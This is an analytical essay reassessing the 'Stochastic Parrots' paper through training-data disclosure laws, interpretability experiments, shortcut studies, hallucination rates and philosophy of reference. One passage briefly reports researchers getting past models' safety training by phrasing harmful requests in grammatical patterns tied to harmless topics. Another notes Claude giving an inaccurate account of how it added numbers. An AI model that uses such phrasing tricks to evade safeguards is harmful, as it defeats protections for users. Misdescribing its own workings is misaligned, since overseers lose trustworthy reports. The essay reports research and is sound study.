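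Few developers allow this kind of inspection. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable "open" models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium, which released its model together with the data and the training code. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the questions and made the test harder. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

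Two governments now require some disclosure of training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content that names the web domains that supplied the most text. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

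California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics on which developers must publish information, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. The summaries so far are vague. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and names broad categories such as public material and data from users.

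Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and help people work out where a system's biases might come from. On 4 March, a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a win for xAI could undermine other disclosure laws.

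Neither law requires what Bender and colleagues asked for. A developer that used the C4 blocklist today could probably comply with California's law by stating that it had removed pages with offensive words. It would not have to find out whose pages it had removed. For C4, outside researchers had to work that out from a public copy of the data.

### The missing workers

The paper does not discuss the people whose labor goes into building the models. Bender took up the subject in a February 2026 lecture. Her slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), list "ghost work", the hidden and often badly paid human work that makes automated systems run, among the ways the AI industry dehumanizes people. In them, she also urges humanities scholars to speak up about exploitative labor practices.

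"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" tells developers to budget for curation and documentation, but it does not consider who would do that work or how it might harm them. Somebody has to read the material that curation removes. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for toxic text.

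## The claim that language models produce text without meaning

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" is on pages 616 and 617 of the paper. Bender and colleagues start from how people understand one another. A speaker has a communicative intent, something to convey, and picks words to suit what the listener already knows and believes. The listener works back from the words to the intent. Readers do the same with a stranger's writing, by forming a rough idea of who wrote it. The argument about language models then has four steps:

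1. A language model learns only from the form of language, the marks on the page. Its training data never included "sharing thoughts with a listener".
2. Its text therefore rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind.
3. People interpret fluent text in a language they know as if somebody meant something by it.
4. The meaning they find in a model's text is therefore their own contribution.

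"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together" word sequences from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". As an example of seemingly coherent output, it gives GPT-3's answer to a question about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The answer was a fluent biography of the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin, with dates, postings and a seat in parliament that he never held.

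### The octopus

The claim that form alone cannot yield meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), an earlier paper on natural language understanding (NLU). Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can convey. To understand e is to recover i. Intents concern things outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, links each expression to its conventional meaning s, which stays the same whoever uses it. A listener gets from e to s by knowing the language, and from s to i by knowing the situation and guessing at the speaker's state of mind. Text contains only e, and Bender and Koller argue that this is too little to learn either relation from.

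Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

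Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with an object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the answer herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no useful answer, and A would notice the deception if she lived long enough.

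Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer it with sensible advice. Their training text goes far beyond the small talk of two islanders and includes many descriptions of ropes, weapons and bears, and they have also had training that O lacked. Bender and Koller had predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but the bear question is no longer such a test.

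### The garden path

In 2021 there was good evidence that models were passing language tests without understanding them. Bender and Koller cite a study by Niven and Kao in which BERT had to choose the assumption that made an argument work. BERT did surprisingly well until the researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that words such as "not" no longer hinted at the right answer. Its score then fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by whether the two shared words. It tended to accept that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". On a test built so that relying on shared words gave the wrong answer, it scored well below chance.

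Bender and colleagues asked whether such results had led the field "down the garden path". About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They thought much of that effort would have been better spent on methods that capture meaning, or on smaller, well-documented datasets in more languages. Their evidence about BERT was sound, but two failed tests of one early model cannot establish their broader conclusion that "no actual language understanding" takes place in any approach based on language models.

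### Text that nobody answers for

The argument about meaning matters in the paper mainly because of the harm that could follow. Readers assume that some person or organisation is responsible for the truth of a text, and with a model's output that may be false. The paper's example of deliberate misuse is extremist recruitment. McGuffie and Newhouse, two researchers on extremism, had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. A group could fill a message board with such posts with little effort, and a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people. McGuffie and Newhouse demonstrated GPT-3's ability but did not document anyone being recruited in this way.

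The other example is a real arrest from 2017. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's translation software rendered it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that this case is different, since a person did mean something by the original post. Fluency was still part of the danger, because a smooth translation gives the reader no sign of an error. But the Guardian reported at the time that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, so the police also failed to make an easy check.

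According to a footnote in the paper, one test of whether software has communicative intent is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada accountable in this way, ordering it to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It would be strange to conclude that the ruling gave the chatbot an intent. Accountability and intent are better treated separately, and most of the paper's practical concerns depend on accountability.

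The paper's conclusion calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". The authors want developers to understand the effects on society before they build software that convincingly imitates people. Companies have since built chatbots that hold conversations and call themselves "I". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that this design strengthens an illusion first seen with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

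### Looking inside the models

The parrot passage combines claims about how models work with claims that depend on definitions. Researchers can examine a model to see whether it represents the world its text describes or assembles words haphazardly. But experiments can't settle whether it has intentions, or whether its words mean anything, until people agree on what counts as an intention or a meaning.

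An early test used the board game Othello. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The moves it proposed were legal 99.99% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible openings did almost as well on games that began with the missing openings.

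The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. It got 1.7% of squares wrong, against 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained model. They then altered the internal activity so that the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. So the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

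Othello-GPT is now an old model, and its world was a board of only 64 squares, but it was trained purely on form. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that text from such a system "can't have been" grounded in a model of the world. The Othello result is a counterexample to that reasoning, at least where the training text contains enough information to reconstruct what it describes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to interpret, made of "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or rhyming words. They traced how features influenced others on the way to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

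For example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and it then wrote the line to end in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

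"Haphazardly stitching" is a poor description of either process. Another of the team's results is more favorable to the parrots paper. Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its explanation followed what people write about addition and had little to do with its own calculation. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

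Two days before Anthropic published this work, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, at the Computer History Museum. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that claims of understanding are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence, and that producing text that looks like reasoning is only a test of how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks cannot show understanding, but thought people could judge it by questioning a model in depth. Tracing a model's internal steps gives better evidence than benchmarks or conversation because it does not depend on how convincing the output seems.

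### Training on more than text

Post-training has also changed what models learn from. Bender and Koller describe a second thought experiment, in which a model reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the code alone does not show. Developers now routinely train models by having them write programs, running those programs and rewarding the ones that pass tests. This gives the models evidence about how programs turn inputs into outputs, which the model in the thought experiment lacked, so by Bender and Koller's own definition they can learn something about what code means.

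Human ratings have a similar effect on the claim that a language model's text is not based on any model of the reader. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio defends most of the parrot passage sentence by sentence, but he finds this claim the hardest part to accept. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *🎯🦜* that a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. He also notes that much of the web is people sharing thoughts with an audience, though he thinks the text preserves only the surface of that activity.

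Rewards for correct answers have had the most dramatic results in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026). The conjecture held that on any polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions, one can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in a number of steps bounded by a single polynomial in n and d. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, verified the disproof.

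Bender and colleagues wrote that the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". That cannot explain a model's proof that passes Lean, because Lean checks proofs without relying on an interpretation of what the author meant. Such a proof is also hard to reconcile with Bender's remark in a lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball.

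She could reply that a formal proof is a manipulation of symbols, and that the paper allowed for models succeeding at tasks "approached by manipulating linguistic form". That reply is consistent, but it makes the limitation much less important than it sounded in 2021. If a system can solve a famous open problem by manipulating form alone, then knowing that it handles only form tells people little about what it can do.

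### Shortcuts and guesses

Newer models still take shortcuts like BERT's. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that models learn to associate grammatical patterns with topics, and sometimes answer based on the pattern instead of the words. A model trained on questions like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to a nonsense question with the same grammar. The researchers found the problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as in models with public parameters. They also got past safety training by phrasing harmful requests in patterns that a model associated with harmless topics.

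*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Bedi and colleagues, replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A doctor who can rule out the wrong options should still get these right. Accuracy fell for all six models tested, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3. The two models trained to reason step by step lost the least accuracy, which suggests that post-training reduces this weakness without removing it.

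A model can also make excellent predictions by relying on shortcuts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between samples. It had learned to continue the orbits without learning Newton's law. This complicates the Othello result, because a model can represent part of a world and still miss the rules that govern it.

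The models in these studies are now old, but leading models still state falsehoods confidently. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published the previous month, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

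The high figures support the paper's warning about trusting fluent text. The low ones are hard to reconcile with its account of the cause, because a system with no information about what it knows could not choose which questions to decline. Caution could explain part of the difference, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But Anthropic's team had found a mechanism for making that choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined by default, and features for familiar names switched that default off. When a name was familiar but the model knew little about the person, it sometimes made up an answer.

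### Whether words need a speaker

None of these experiments shows that a model means what it writes. One philosophical reply is that its words may have meaning anyway. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's word "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with Luke, a student who has read one inaccurate line about Peano and texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since Gödel proved the result.

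Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is wrong. When Luke says "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to him. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this "externalist" account of reference. A language model also gets its words from that community. The words in its training data have a history of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough to connect them to the world, even if the model has no access to it.

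The answer depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the way Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model looks closer to Luke than to the ants, but do not claim to have proved it. They also distinguish their question from Bender and Koller's, which was whether a model can learn meaning in a sense broader than reference. On their view, a model's sentence could refer to Peano, and be false, even if nobody intended to say it. That would count against "without any reference to meaning" but not against the claim about communicative intent.

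### The authors' replies in 2026

In March 2026, Mitchell wrote that "stochastic parrot" refers to large language models, not whole AI systems. Bender made the same point to IEEE Spectrum in June, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. The correction is fair because an AI product may combine a language model with search, a calculator or a proof checker. The distinction helps defend the claim against the Hirsch result if other software contributed much of that result, but not against the findings on Othello-GPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers examined the model itself.

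Post-training makes it harder to say which systems the parrot argument covers. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained "only on the task of string prediction", and today's chatbots do not fit that definition because they receive further training. If the argument covers only such systems, it no longer applies to the products people use. Yet Bender wrote in January 2026 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". That claim needs an argument that accounts for their later training.

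In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender calls the phrase a description, not a hypothesis, so on her view new test results do not refute it. But a description can be wrong, and the 2021 passage describes models as having no model of the world and stitching words together haphazardly. The Othello and Claude experiments are evidence about both claims. Bender's own encyclopedia article also uses the term "an alternative hypothesis" for the idea that models only reproduce the distribution of word forms and testers mistake this for reasoning. Treating it as a hypothesis is better because evidence can then count for or against it.

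Bender also agrees that a model's output can be new, which answers people who take "parrot" to mean that models only copy. This fits the original wording, since stitching old pieces together can make something nobody has written before. She goes further by granting that models trained on both images and text have a thin kind of understanding, because they can link words to something outside language. The leading chatbots now accept images, so this concession applies to many of the systems that people still call stochastic parrots.

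Some defenders of the phrase "stochastic parrots" would drop the argument about what language models can do. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that the issue is in what way the models work and who bears the burden, not whether they work. Salvaggio understands stochastic parrots as systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and "operate without accountability". Evidence that a model can write a correct proof or has an internal map of a game board does not refute that version. It is also narrower than what Bender and her co-authors wrote in 2021.
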